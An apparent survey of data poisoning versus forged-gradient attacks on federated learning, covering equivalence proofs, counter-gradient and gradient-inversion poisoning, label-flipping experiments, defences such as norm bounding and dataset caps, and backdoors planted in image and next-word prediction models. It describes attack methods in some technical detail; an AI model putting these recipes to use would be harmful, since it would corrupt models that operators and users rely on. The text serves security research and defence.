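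Logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax layer, behaves differently. Even if inputs can be arbitrarily large, every gradient $g$ that data can produce satisfies $w^\top g\ge -0.28$, where $w$ is the weight vector. Training moves against the gradient, so data can enlarge the weights along their present direction only slowly. This is because an example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient. But an enormous input with the wrong label produces an enormous gradient, so poisoned data can push the weights the opposite way without limit and reverse the model's predictions.

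### When the two attacks are equivalent

For one class of federated systems, the restriction to real data costs the attacker nothing in the end. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised learning, in which each user $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ and the server maintains a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

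$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n).$$

The first sum measures how badly the local models fit their users' data, and the second measures how far they are from the global model. A common choice for $\mathcal{R}$ is the squared distance, $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$. In each round, a user sends the server the gradient of $\mathcal{R}$ with respect to $\rho$, which the server uses to move the global model toward the user's local model.

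The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The losses $\mathcal{L}_n$ are convex, which means roughly that they are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- A user who labels enough examples according to some preferred model ends up with a local model as close to it as desired, whatever data the other users supply. The paper proves that linear and logistic regression have this property.
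- The learning rate is constant, and the forged gradients settle towards a limit.

For any target model, some forged-gradient attack brings the global model to the target if and only if, for every margin $\varepsilon>0$, some poisoned dataset brings it within $\varepsilon$ of the target.

The proof uses a "model attack" as an intermediate step, in which the attacker substitutes a false local model and otherwise follows the protocol. Because the forged gradients converge, a fixed local model can have nearly the same effect. The attacker then labels many examples with the false model, and correct training on those examples recovers it.

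Suppose the global model is a single number and three honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, 1 and 2. The attacker wants a global model of 5. With squared distances, the global model settles at the average of the four local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 17. In linear regression, that model predicts $17x$ for an input $x$. The attacker therefore supplies many examples with labels 17 times their inputs, and the unmodified program learns a local model close to 17 from them.

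This is compatible with the limit on one example's gradient because the theorem doesn't limit the number of examples. The local loss is also a sum over examples, not an average, so more data gives a stronger pull towards the false model. In linear regression one example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a basic outlier check could catch such an example, and that the attacker could instead spread the attack over about $N^2$ examples with inputs of ordinary size.

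Because of the equivalence, the limits on defending against forged gradients also apply to poisoned data. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average honest model will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With two malicious users among ten, this bound is a quarter of that disagreement.

Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons together with their connections leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can single out one set of parameters. The theory applies to the last layer when all earlier layers are fixed, but the attacker then needs inputs that the earlier layers turn into the required features. A generative network might supply such inputs in some applications.

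### The counter-gradient attack

The attacker in the example had to know the honest users' models. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a counter-gradient attack, which infers those users' combined gradient from the global model alone. The attacker subtracts their own contribution from the change between the last two global models, which leaves the total that the others sent. Assuming that the others will send much the same again, the attacker sends the gradient that cancels this total and moves the model towards the target. When this process converges, the final gradient determines the false local model, which in turn determines the labels of the poisoned data.

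The researchers tried the attack on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. The attacker, an eleventh user, wanted the global model to read every digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. Forged gradients achieved this when distances were squared.

A poisoned dataset of 2,000 images did the same against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker placed these images near the boundaries between classes, where labels reveal most about the boundaries' location. Their pixel values fell outside the valid range, which a simple check could detect. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed much more data.

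The counter-gradient attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$. Under the squared distance, a local model pulls harder the farther away it is, without limit. Under the plain distance, the pull never exceeds $\lambda$, so the server can discard any gradient longer than that as impossible. In the example with local models at 0, 1, 2 and 17, the global model would settle between 1 and 2, as a median does, and moving the false model from 17 to 17 million would change nothing. The vulnerability therefore came largely from the squared distance.

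### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether data could imitate forged gradients in the deep networks that the theorem doesn't cover. They adapted gradient inversion, a technique for reconstructing private training images from their gradients. Here the attacker starts with a malicious gradient and searches for images that would produce a similar one. Such images may not exist, whereas in ordinary gradient inversion a solution always exists because real images produced the gradient.

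The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments could read the current weights and knew the training method and the aggregation rule. They could not see the honest batch, but they could estimate its gradient from similar images they had. At every step they computed new poisoned images and added them to the batch. Poisoned images made up between 1% and 48% of each batch.

They imitated three malicious gradients. The first was meant to reverse the direction of training, and the second to stall training by pushing at right angles to that direction. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts the average honest gradient by a multiple of the honest gradients' spread, so that it can be mistaken for ordinary variation.

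With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and averaging, forging 1% of the gradients in any of the three ways reduced a small convolutional network to random guessing on CIFAR-10. At 1%, poisoned images imitating the Little is Enough gradients made training diverge in three of four runs, while keeping valid pixel values. Images imitating the other two kinds of forged gradient slowed training slightly at most.

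The difference was much larger with Adam, a training method that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The table gives the network's best accuracy on held-out images under the Little is Enough attack. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1% in the fourth pass over the data.

| Malicious share of the batch | Forged gradients | Poisoned images | Pass at which the poisoned run peaked |
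|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

Forged gradients left the network no better than guessing among ten classes. Poisoned images lowered its accuracy by at most five percentage points and made training take longer. But Adam gave only partial protection. When the researchers used it to train a small vision transformer, poisoned images that imitated the other two gradients could reduce accuracy to chance, though only when the share of poisoned images was high.

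Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, blocked gradients from only some types of poisoned images. When up to 10% of gradients were malicious, it accepted fewer than 1% of those from images designed to reverse training. It accepted over 90% of those from images designed to imitate the Little is Enough attack, and these drastically reduced accuracy when they made up 5% of gradients. Attacks with high acceptance rates did not always succeed, and Multi-Krum made training more robust overall.

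The attack worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when their values had to be valid, and worst when every poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. This fits the picture of nested regions, in which each restriction on the data removes some of the gradients that an attacker could use.

### Labels alone

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied an attacker who can change labels but not images. Changing a label from $y$ to $c$ adds $(e_y-e_c)x^\top$ to the softmax gradient. Under plain averaging, the attacker can therefore calculate each flip's effect on the combined gradient independently of the others, rank the examples by how strongly a flip would turn the gradient against the honest direction, and flip the highest-ranked ones. They prove that no other choice of the same number of flips does better in that round, although a different sequence might do more harm over a whole run.

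On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these choices generally did more damage than the same number of random flips. Altering just 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. Flipping half the labels in a fifth of the data is often worse than flipping every label in a tenth of it, though both alter 10% of the total, because the attacker can pick the most damaging examples from a larger pool.

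With a two-layer network, the chosen flips did almost as much harm as forged Little is Enough gradients under both the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Three features of the comparison weaken it as evidence that the two attacks are equally harmful. The forger used a fixed multiplier instead of tuning it to the aggregation rule. The trimmed mean discarded only 10% of the values at each end, although the malicious share went up to 45%. The researchers also matched the share of flipped labels to the share of forging clients, but an attacker who picks the best labels to flip may have access to many more examples than they alter.

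The flips were hard to detect from gradient length. After the researchers scaled every image to length 1, the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, whereas a flip in the three-class example made the gradient ten times as long. The model's confidence probably explains the difference. A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has $\lVert p-e_y\rVert=0.95$ whether the label is correct or wrong. Flipped labels produce noticeably longer gradients only once the model gives the correct class a high probability.

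El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume an attacker who reads the model and the honest gradients in every round and chooses new labels each time. Their result shows that controlling labels can be enough for an attacker with this knowledge, but it provides little evidence about what a labelling contractor who never sees the model could do.

### Worst cases under a robust aggregator

The comparison changes once the server replaces the plain average with a robust aggregator. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the smallest training error that a server can guarantee against each kind of attacker. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, the unavoidable error in both cases is of the order

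$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Poisoned data alone can force an error of this order. A trimmed mean combined with momentum, which smooths each client's gradients over time, achieves the same order even against forged updates. The result holds for smooth losses that slope clearly towards their minimum everywhere, including some non-convex ones.

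A server cannot always tell poisoned data from honest data that is merely unusual. Suppose eight of ten clients have data centred on 0 and two have data centred on 1. No client forges its update, but the server knows that two clients have poisoned data. If the two unusual clients are the poisoned ones, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are poisoned, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any estimate it makes of the honest average is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

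The 2024 paper also considers an attacker who can corrupt $b$ of the $m$ records at every client. The corruption adds an error of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the variation among records within a client. When clients differ greatly from one another, an attacker does more harm by corrupting all the data of a tenth of the clients than by corrupting a tenth of the data at every client.

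These results concern the loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that forged updates can do strictly more harm than poisoned data can to generalisation, the model's performance on new data. They measured stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any test example can change if one honest training example changes. A method that reacts strongly to single examples may fit its training data well and still fail on new data.

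The server averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best with one another, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. For convex losses, poisoned data worsens stability by a term of order $f/(n-f)$. If at least a third of the clients are malicious, forged updates can worsen it by a term of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With five attackers among 15 clients, the expression is 0.5 for poisoned data and 1.0 for forged updates. With seven attackers, it is 0.88 for poisoned data and 2.65 for forged updates.

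The forger has two advantages over the poisoner in the proof. First, the forger can send longer updates. A poisoned update is still the gradient of the prescribed loss, which limits its length. With five forgers among 15 clients, the worst-case attack sends values twice as long as that limit, and the aggregation rule still accepts them. Second, the forger can watch the other clients' messages and suddenly change behaviour when a single honest example changes, while a poisoner who fixed the data before training cannot react.

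Boudou and colleagues could not prove a difference of this order when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. In simulations with 15 clients, forged updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven, but the difference could be a constant factor when there are few attackers. The gap may also close if honest clients keep drawing fresh examples. Boudou and colleagues report that earlier work in that setting found the two attacks comparable on new data as well. Training on a hospital's fixed archive is therefore closer to the setting of their theorem than training on a stream of newly typed text.

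### Clients that take many local steps

These experiments did not test any attack with clients that take hundreds of steps between messages, as clients do in federated averaging. Extra steps raise the limit on the size of an update. If a client takes 300 steps, every input has length 1 or less and the learning rate is 0.01, the softmax layer can move by at most $300\times0.01\times\sqrt2\approx4.2$. A dataset ten times as large raises the limit to 42.

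Actual poisoned updates usually stay well below it, because the gradient from a wrong label shrinks as the local model learns that label. In the three-class example, suppose the client takes four steps on the flipped example alone, with a learning rate of 1. The successive gradients have lengths 1.33, 1.12, 0.72 and 0.43. After three steps the local model gives the wrong class a probability of 66%, so there is less error left to correct.

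Many local steps are a problem for the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which searches for images that produce the desired gradient at the current weights. The first local step changes the weights, and the same images may then produce a gradient in another direction. To control the whole update, the attacker would have to find data that produces the desired result after hundreds of steps.

By contrast, more local steps help an attacker whose data describes a consistent false model, because they bring the client closer to that model. If local training runs until it converges, federated averaging with equal weights computes the average of the local models. With local models of 0, 1, 2 and 17, the result is 5, as in personalised learning with squared distances. For simple convex models, long local training should therefore make the construction of Farhadkhani and colleagues more relevant to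 ordinary federated learning, although their theorem does not cover that case directly. Boudou and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they leave methods that save communication through longer local training to future work.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

Under the equivalence theorem, the poisoned dataset is fixed, so an offline attacker does not have to revise it during training. But the attacker has to find that dataset without seeing the global model. In the four-user example, an attacker who wrongly believed that the honest models averaged 1, when they really averaged 2, would get a global model of 5.75 instead of 5. That error would matter to an attacker who needs an exact target, but hardly to one who only wants to make the model worse.

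For neural networks, the successful attacks are much less useful to an attacker without access to the model. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker needs the current weights for every new set of images. They leave open whether a substitute model would work instead, and whether an attacker could succeed while changing the poison less often. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest training a substitute model on the attacker's own data. They expect this to weaken the attack but did not test it.

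*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) is a better guide to offline attacks. The attacker computes the poison once, adds it to the clean data, and has no further influence while the victim trains a new model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, poison equal to 3% of the clean training set lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Adding the same amount of data with labels flipped by a fixed rule lowered it by only 0.16 points. The stronger attack took 162 hours to compute on eight graphics processors, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the type of network and the training procedure. A stranger who poisons a few phones doesn't know the clean training data and may know little about the network or the training procedure.

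However much computing power an attacker has, reaching a given target model can require a minimum amount of poisoned data, which Lu and colleagues derive in their 2023 paper. For logistic regression with target weights $w$, let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean data at those weights. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must be at least $w^\top g/0.28$. If $w^\top g$ is 0.05, the attacker must add about 18 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. With fewer, no choice of poisoned data can make the target a resting point of training. If $w^\top g$ is negative, any positive amount can be enough.

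The same paper compares poisoned data with direct changes to a model's parameters, which is in effect what a forger does. On MNIST, the 3% poison moved the parameters of a convolutional network by 74% of their original length and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct change of only 50%, in a much more harmful direction, lowered it by 24.78 points.

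## How far can poisoned data lower a federated model's accuracy?

Most experiments on complete federated systems have used a simple form of poisoning, in which some clients' examples have wrong labels. The reported accuracy losses range from 0.1 to almost 50 percentage points, mainly because attackers controlled one in a thousand clients in some experiments and four in ten in others.

### Flipping the labels of one class

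Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), evenly at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their pictures of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise followed the protocol. The attack required no knowledge of the model.

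The researchers measured recall, the share of a class's test pictures that the model classifies correctly. These are their results for dogs, averaged over ten runs:

| Malicious clients | Loss of recall for dogs (points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, and failing to recognise any of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 6.9 points. The model probably offset part of this loss by recognising more cats. In a model with 100 equally common classes, the same attack could lower accuracy by less than one point.

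Classes that the model already confused were not always the easiest targets. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet relabelling airplanes as birds often did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats.

The damage depended heavily on when the attackers took part. The model recovered from attackers who took part only in the first 75 rounds, and usually ended up as good as one trained without them. When attackers took part only after round 75, recall fell sharply in rounds with many of them and rose again in rounds with few. If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round picks five clients at random, a round has a 42% chance of including at least one malicious client and a 7% chance of including two or more, which then supply at least 40% of the average.

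The final model therefore depended on whether the last round included an attacker. Recall for dogs ended at 57.5% if it did and 73.1% if it did not. Across the three class pairs tested on each dataset, an attacker in the last round lowered final recall by an average of 12.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

Attackers can also make their clients more likely to take part in training without changing the software, for instance by keeping phones charging on wi-fi when most other phones are in use. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious and they were much more available than honest ones after round 75, recall could fall by more than 20 points.

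Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also report that late poisoning does more harm than early poisoning. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something else. Wrong labels that stay on a client poison the late rounds too. With 10% of clients compromised but highly available, the poison usually took several rounds to work, and its effect could last for 30 to 50 rounds, a slower recovery than Tolpegin and colleagues saw.

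### One compromised client in a thousand

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of compromised clients in much larger populations. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records).

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 62 | 10 | 100 |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients picked per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
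| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Compromised clients at 0.1% | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Average examples per honest client | about 20 | 50 | about 37 |
| Examples per poisoned client | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

The attackers flipped labels in one of two ways. Static flipping follows a fixed rule. In dynamic flipping, the attacker trains a substitute model on the compromised clients' data and gives each example the label with the lowest predicted probability under that model. The dynamic attack was weaker when the substitute had a different architecture from the real model. For each dataset, the researchers reported whichever method did more harm.

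The attackers enlarged the poisoned sets by pooling the data of all compromised clients and adding noisy copies. On FEMNIST, clients make five passes over their data in batches of ten, so an honest client with 20 images takes 10 steps, while a poisoned client with 20,000 images takes 10,000 steps. The poisoned client's update is therefore larger and moves a plain average further.

The paper contains two sets of figures for FEMNIST under plain averaging:

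| | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| Loss from poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | 2.0 points | about 5 points |
| Loss from forged updates, 0.01% of clients | 10.0 points | about 2 points |

The two versions differ even on which attack does more harm. For the other two datasets, the introduction reports that poisoned data lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 (from 86.6% to 85.1%) and by 0.1 points on Purchase (from 85.4% to 85.3%). The results section describes these drops only as very low, and the appendix lists the accuracy on Purchase without an attack as 81.2% rather than 85.4%. The safest reading is that poisoning 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by between 2 and 5 points on FEMNIST and by less on the other two datasets.

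Whether that is a small loss depends on the service. Shejwalkar and colleagues call a loss of 5 points very low when they discuss these results, but earlier in the paper they argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system, because a competitor could gain an advantage by causing it.

### How often the server picks a poisoned client

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the small losses by the way the server picks clients. In the FEMNIST experiment, 34 of 34,000 clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round. The chance that a round includes at least one of the 34 is about

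$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%,$$

which amounts to 24 or 25 of the 500 rounds. An average client takes part only 0.74 times during the whole of training, and nearly half of the compromised clients never take part at all. A poisoned client that does take part supplies one of 50 updates, and honest clients then have about 20 rounds on average to repair the damage before the next one appears.

In the experiments, the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. This is expected because a server that picked 100 clients instead of 50 would pick poisoned ones about twice as often, but each would have half the weight.

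Picking more clients does help an attacker who forges updates, since a single forged update can ruin a plain average.

### Best round or last round

Shejwalkar and colleagues define the impact of an attack as

$$I = A - A^*,$$

where $A$ is the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round without an attack, and $A^*$ is the highest that it reaches in any round under attack. Suppose a model would reach 83% without an attack. Under attack it reaches 82% in round 400, then declines to 70% by the end. The impact is one point, although the final model is 13 points worse than it should be.

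The results for forged updates suggest how much this measure can understate the damage. At 0.01%, about three of the 34,000 FEMNIST clients are compromised, and the server has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them during 500 rounds. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, one forged update completely poisons an averaged model and prevents any further learning. Most of these runs should therefore have ended with a useless model, yet the reported loss is 2 or 10 points, because the measure still counts the accuracy that the model had reached before the server first picked a compromised client.

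Poisoned data does less damage at a time, but reporting the best round hides swings like those Tolpegin and colleagues observed. The published results therefore do not show that the final models were as accurate as the best ones.

The measure is reasonable for an operator who tests the model after every round on trustworthy data and releases the best version. An operator without such data may release the last version, so an average over the final rounds is more informative for them. Chen and colleagues argue that, besides the last round's result, researchers should report how stable an attack's effect is over time and how much the attack lowers ordinary accuracy. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) adds that a single global accuracy can hide large differences between clients. If an attack affected only one character on FEMNIST, people who often write that character would lose far more accuracy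 than the average suggests.

### Norm bounding and dataset caps

Shejwalkar and colleagues repeated the attacks with three other aggregation rules: norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 0.1% of clients poisoned, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point under every rule on every dataset. Even with 1% poisoned, it usually fell by less than one point.

Norm bounding performed about as well as the more elaborate rules and needs little more computation on the server than plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates. Norm bounding shortens the long updates that come from thousands of steps on wrong labels, but their direction remains harmful, and the attacks became effective again when 10% of clients were compromised. On FEMNIST at that share, however, the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding.

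Multi-Krum discarded most updates computed from poisoned datasets even slightly larger than an average honest client's, so the attackers could use only about ten images per client.

A still simpler defence is to limit how many examples each client may use. The researchers tested poisoned sets ranging from the size of an average honest client's dataset to 10,000 times that size. When at most 1% of clients were compromised, they report that sets up to 1,000 times the average size caused negligible accuracy losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the server used plain averaging. They conclude that capping dataset size can be highly effective against untargeted data poisoning, without any robust aggregator.

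A cap on the number of examples per client works particularly well against an attacker who controls only the data, because the unmodified client program can count the examples and ignore any beyond the limit. An attacker who has altered the software could disregard the cap.

The evidence for how much a cap helps is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Poisoned clients with 20,000 images each lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by about 5 points, but that is about 1,000 times the average, a size at which the later experiment supposedly found negligible harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues also write that losses under plain averaging are "non-trivial and dataset dependent". A cap should still help because it reduces the number of harmful steps a client can take, but these figures do not show where to set it.

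Data poisoning also does less damage when honest clients hold more data. When they held an average of 50 images on CIFAR-10 or 200 on FEMNIST, plain averaging withstood data poisoning even with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore also suggest a minimum dataset size.

### Poisoned records inside institutions

For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that all took part in every round. Some of the institutions' users, such as patients or bank customers, were attackers, and each attacker could contribute 100 times the average amount of data. Under plain averaging, the attacks had a negligible effect whether the attackers were spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. The researchers conclude that data poisoning is "completely ineffective" in production cross-silo systems.

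That conclusion is too broad for small federations. The compromised fraction in this experiment is a share of users. In the paper's illustration, 50 malicious users either each send their data to a different institution or all send it to the same one. In the second case, only one institution in 50, or 2%, has poisoned data. In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is 10% of the institutions, and an insider there could alter far more records than a few patients could.

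### Experiments with 10% to 40% of clients

Later experiments with few clients and many attackers have found much larger losses. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all taking part in each of 100 rounds. Label proportions differed moderately between clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 1). Attackers swapped labels in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, and otherwise trained normally. The table gives accuracy over the last ten rounds under plain averaging. The third column is the product of the first two, so it is approximate when clients hold different amounts of data.

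| Malicious clients | Labels each one flips | Approximate share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 74.3% |
| 40% | A quarter | 10% | 73.6% |
| 40% | Half | 20% | 71.9% |
| 30% | All | 30% | 61.0% |
| 40% | All | 40% | 44.2% |

Accuracy follows the share of wrong labels much more closely than the share of malicious clients. It hardly changes until about a fifth of the labels are wrong, then falls quickly. When attackers swap labels between pairs of classes, every mislabelled example in a class gets the same wrong label, so at 40% the wrong label is nearly as common as the correct one. On MNIST, this attack by 40 of 100 clients reduced accuracy to 49.8%, while the best defences kept it at 98.7%. A cap on dataset size would not have prevented these losses, because the attackers did not enlarge their datasets.

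Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested poisoning during fine-tuning. Ten clients trained only the last layer of a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy. Flipping the labels of one class worked only when the attacker relabelled most of that class. The amount of poisoned data that reached the average explained the strength of attacks better than the nominal share of malicious clients did.

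In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared flipped labels with forged updates when all clients take part in every round. Flipping the labels of chosen classes lowered average accuracy across the defences from 95.1% to 91.5% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Reversing the sign of updates lowered it to 57.9% on MNIST and 54.2% on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat favours forged updates, because they were designed to do general damage, while the label flips were designed to cause particular mistakes.

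Chen and colleagues partly support the earlier scepticism about large accuracy losses. When they selected clients at random and gave them different data and computing resources, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests lost their effect. Some attacks assume that a malicious client can take part in several consecutive rounds, but if the server picks 10% of clients at random each round, a given client's chance of being picked in five particular consecutive rounds is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. However, many of the attacks they tested alter the update as well as the data, and no experiment had less than 1% of clients compromised.

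### What explains the disagreement

How far accuracy falls depends mostly on the fraction of clients that are compromised. With 10% of clients poisoned, experiments on simple label flipping largely agree that the losses are small. Rahman and colleagues saw little sign of damage, and Tolpegin and colleagues' model lost 7.9 points of recall for dogs, which corresponds to less than one point of overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues also report negligible losses at 10%, as long as poisoned clients hold no more than 100 times the average amount of data. The large losses appear when 30% or 40% of clients are poisoned, or three or four hospitals out of ten.

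The number of clients also limits how small an attack can be and affects how much the model fluctuates. When the server picks five clients per round, attackers may supply none of the updates in one round and two fifths in the next. In rounds of several hundred clients, the attackers' share of the updates stays close to their share of all clients. Partial participation does not by itself protect the model when attackers are numerous. When Rahman and colleagues picked only half of the clients in each round, with 40% malicious, accuracy was 46.1%, about the same as with full participation.

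Heterogeneity has a less consistent effect. With 40% of clients flipping all their labels, Rahman and colleagues measured 42.1% accuracy when every client had the same mix of classes and 44.2% under moderate skew. Under strong skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), accuracy was 57.6% without attackers and 43.8% with them. Much of the loss came from the skew itself, and results varied so much between repeated runs (a standard deviation of about 9 points) that a small effect of poisoning would have been undetectable. Skew also caused much of the loss in Zhang and colleagues' averages on CIFAR-10. When clients sent an update after every training step, uneven data lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 63.0% without an attack, and label flipping lowered it by only one more point.

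When data is spread very unevenly across clients, the share of clients an attacker controls is also a poor guide to its influence. In Rahman and colleagues' most uneven split, clients held between 143 and 10,704 images, and the largest of the 20 clients held about a fifth of the training data.

The effect of poisoned data also depends on the task. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), malware detectors withstood large shares of poisoned clients better than spam detectors did. Nguyen and colleagues describe MNIST as highly sensitive to clients with wrong labels, so results on it may not hold for harder image datasets.

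All these experiments on accuracy used flipped labels, which may be much weaker than the best poison available. Shejwalkar and colleagues set aside optimised poison because computing it for part of MNIST had taken about ten days in earlier work, which also found it ineffective. But the optimised poison that Lu, Kamath and Yu tested outside federated learning did far more harm than the same amount of data with flipped labels. The results with flipped labels are therefore only a minimum for the damage to expect from an insider who knows enough to compute optimised poison.

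## Can poisoned data alone plant a backdoor in a federated model?

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor without tampering with updates, but only if the poisoned clients take part often or the backdoor concerns inputs that honest clients rarely have. Researchers who tested less favourable conditions in 2018 concluded that averaging defeats data poisoning. Later experiments on image and language models have produced backdoor success rates above 70%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

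### Why honest clients offer less resistance

An attacker who relabels dogs as cats competes with every honest client that has pictures of dogs. Suppose training finds the best fit to all clients' data together. For a group of similar inputs, let $h$ be the number of examples with the correct label and $p$ the number with the attacker's label. The loss on this group is lowest when the model gives the attacker's label a probability of

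$$\frac{p}{p+h}.$$

If all clients have the same number of dog pictures and a tenth of the clients relabel theirs, this probability is 10% and the model still predicts "dog". If the attacker also stamps a small mark on the pictures before relabelling them, $h$ is zero for marked pictures because honest clients have none. The best fit then gives the attacker's label a probability of 100% on those pictures, however small $p$ is.

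Perifanis and Pavlidis relabelled sketches of circles as donuts and found that honest clients' examples strongly protect an ordinary class. Without an attack, the model mistook 0.6% of circles for donuts. The attack was still ineffective when half of the clients, holding 50.1% of the training data, were malicious. It began to work in a run where three malicious clients happened to hold 64.3% of the circles, but the model still misclassified only 12.6% of circles after 50 rounds.

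The formula overstates the advantage of a backdoor, because a marked picture of a dog still looks like a dog. Honest clients keep training the model to label such pictures as dogs, so for the backdoor to work, the model has to learn that the mark outweighs everything else in the picture. The formula also describes only the end point of training, which a federated model may never reach.

### Dilution and forgetting

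Averaging dilutes a poisoned update, and in rounds without a poisoned client, further training can make the model forget part of the backdoor.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let the strength of a backdoor run from 0 to 1. When one of $m$ equally weighted clients in a round is poisoned, assume that the strength moves $1/m$ of the way towards 1. In every other round, it shrinks by a fraction $d$. If one poisoned client takes part in every tenth round, the strength just after that round settles at

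$$s=\frac{1/m}{1-(1-1/m)(1-d)^9}.$$

| Clients per round | Forgetting per clean round | Strength after a poisoned round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 23% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

Without forgetting, dilution only delays the attack. The backdoor reaches half strength after about 70 rounds with ten clients per round, and after about 690 rounds with a hundred. With even slight forgetting, dilution can keep the backdoor weak permanently. Real networks don't follow this simple rule, but it helps explain why the attack failed in short experiments with common inputs and worked in longer ones with rare inputs.

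### Poisoned data compared with forged updates

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared the two attacks directly. In the CIFAR-10 task, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds, and only the attacker's clients had training pictures with that feature. In a second task, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 users per round, and the attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. The forger multiplied the malicious update by 100 so that it replaced the shared model.

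Over 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker who forged updates on 1% of clients did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%. In word prediction, an attacker who forged updates needed 0.01% of clients to make the model suggest the chosen word about half the time. For a similar effect, data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients according to the paper's results section, or 0.5% (400 of 80,000) according to its introduction. Data poisoning therefore needed 50 to 250 times as many clients as forging. The backdoors had little or no effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs.

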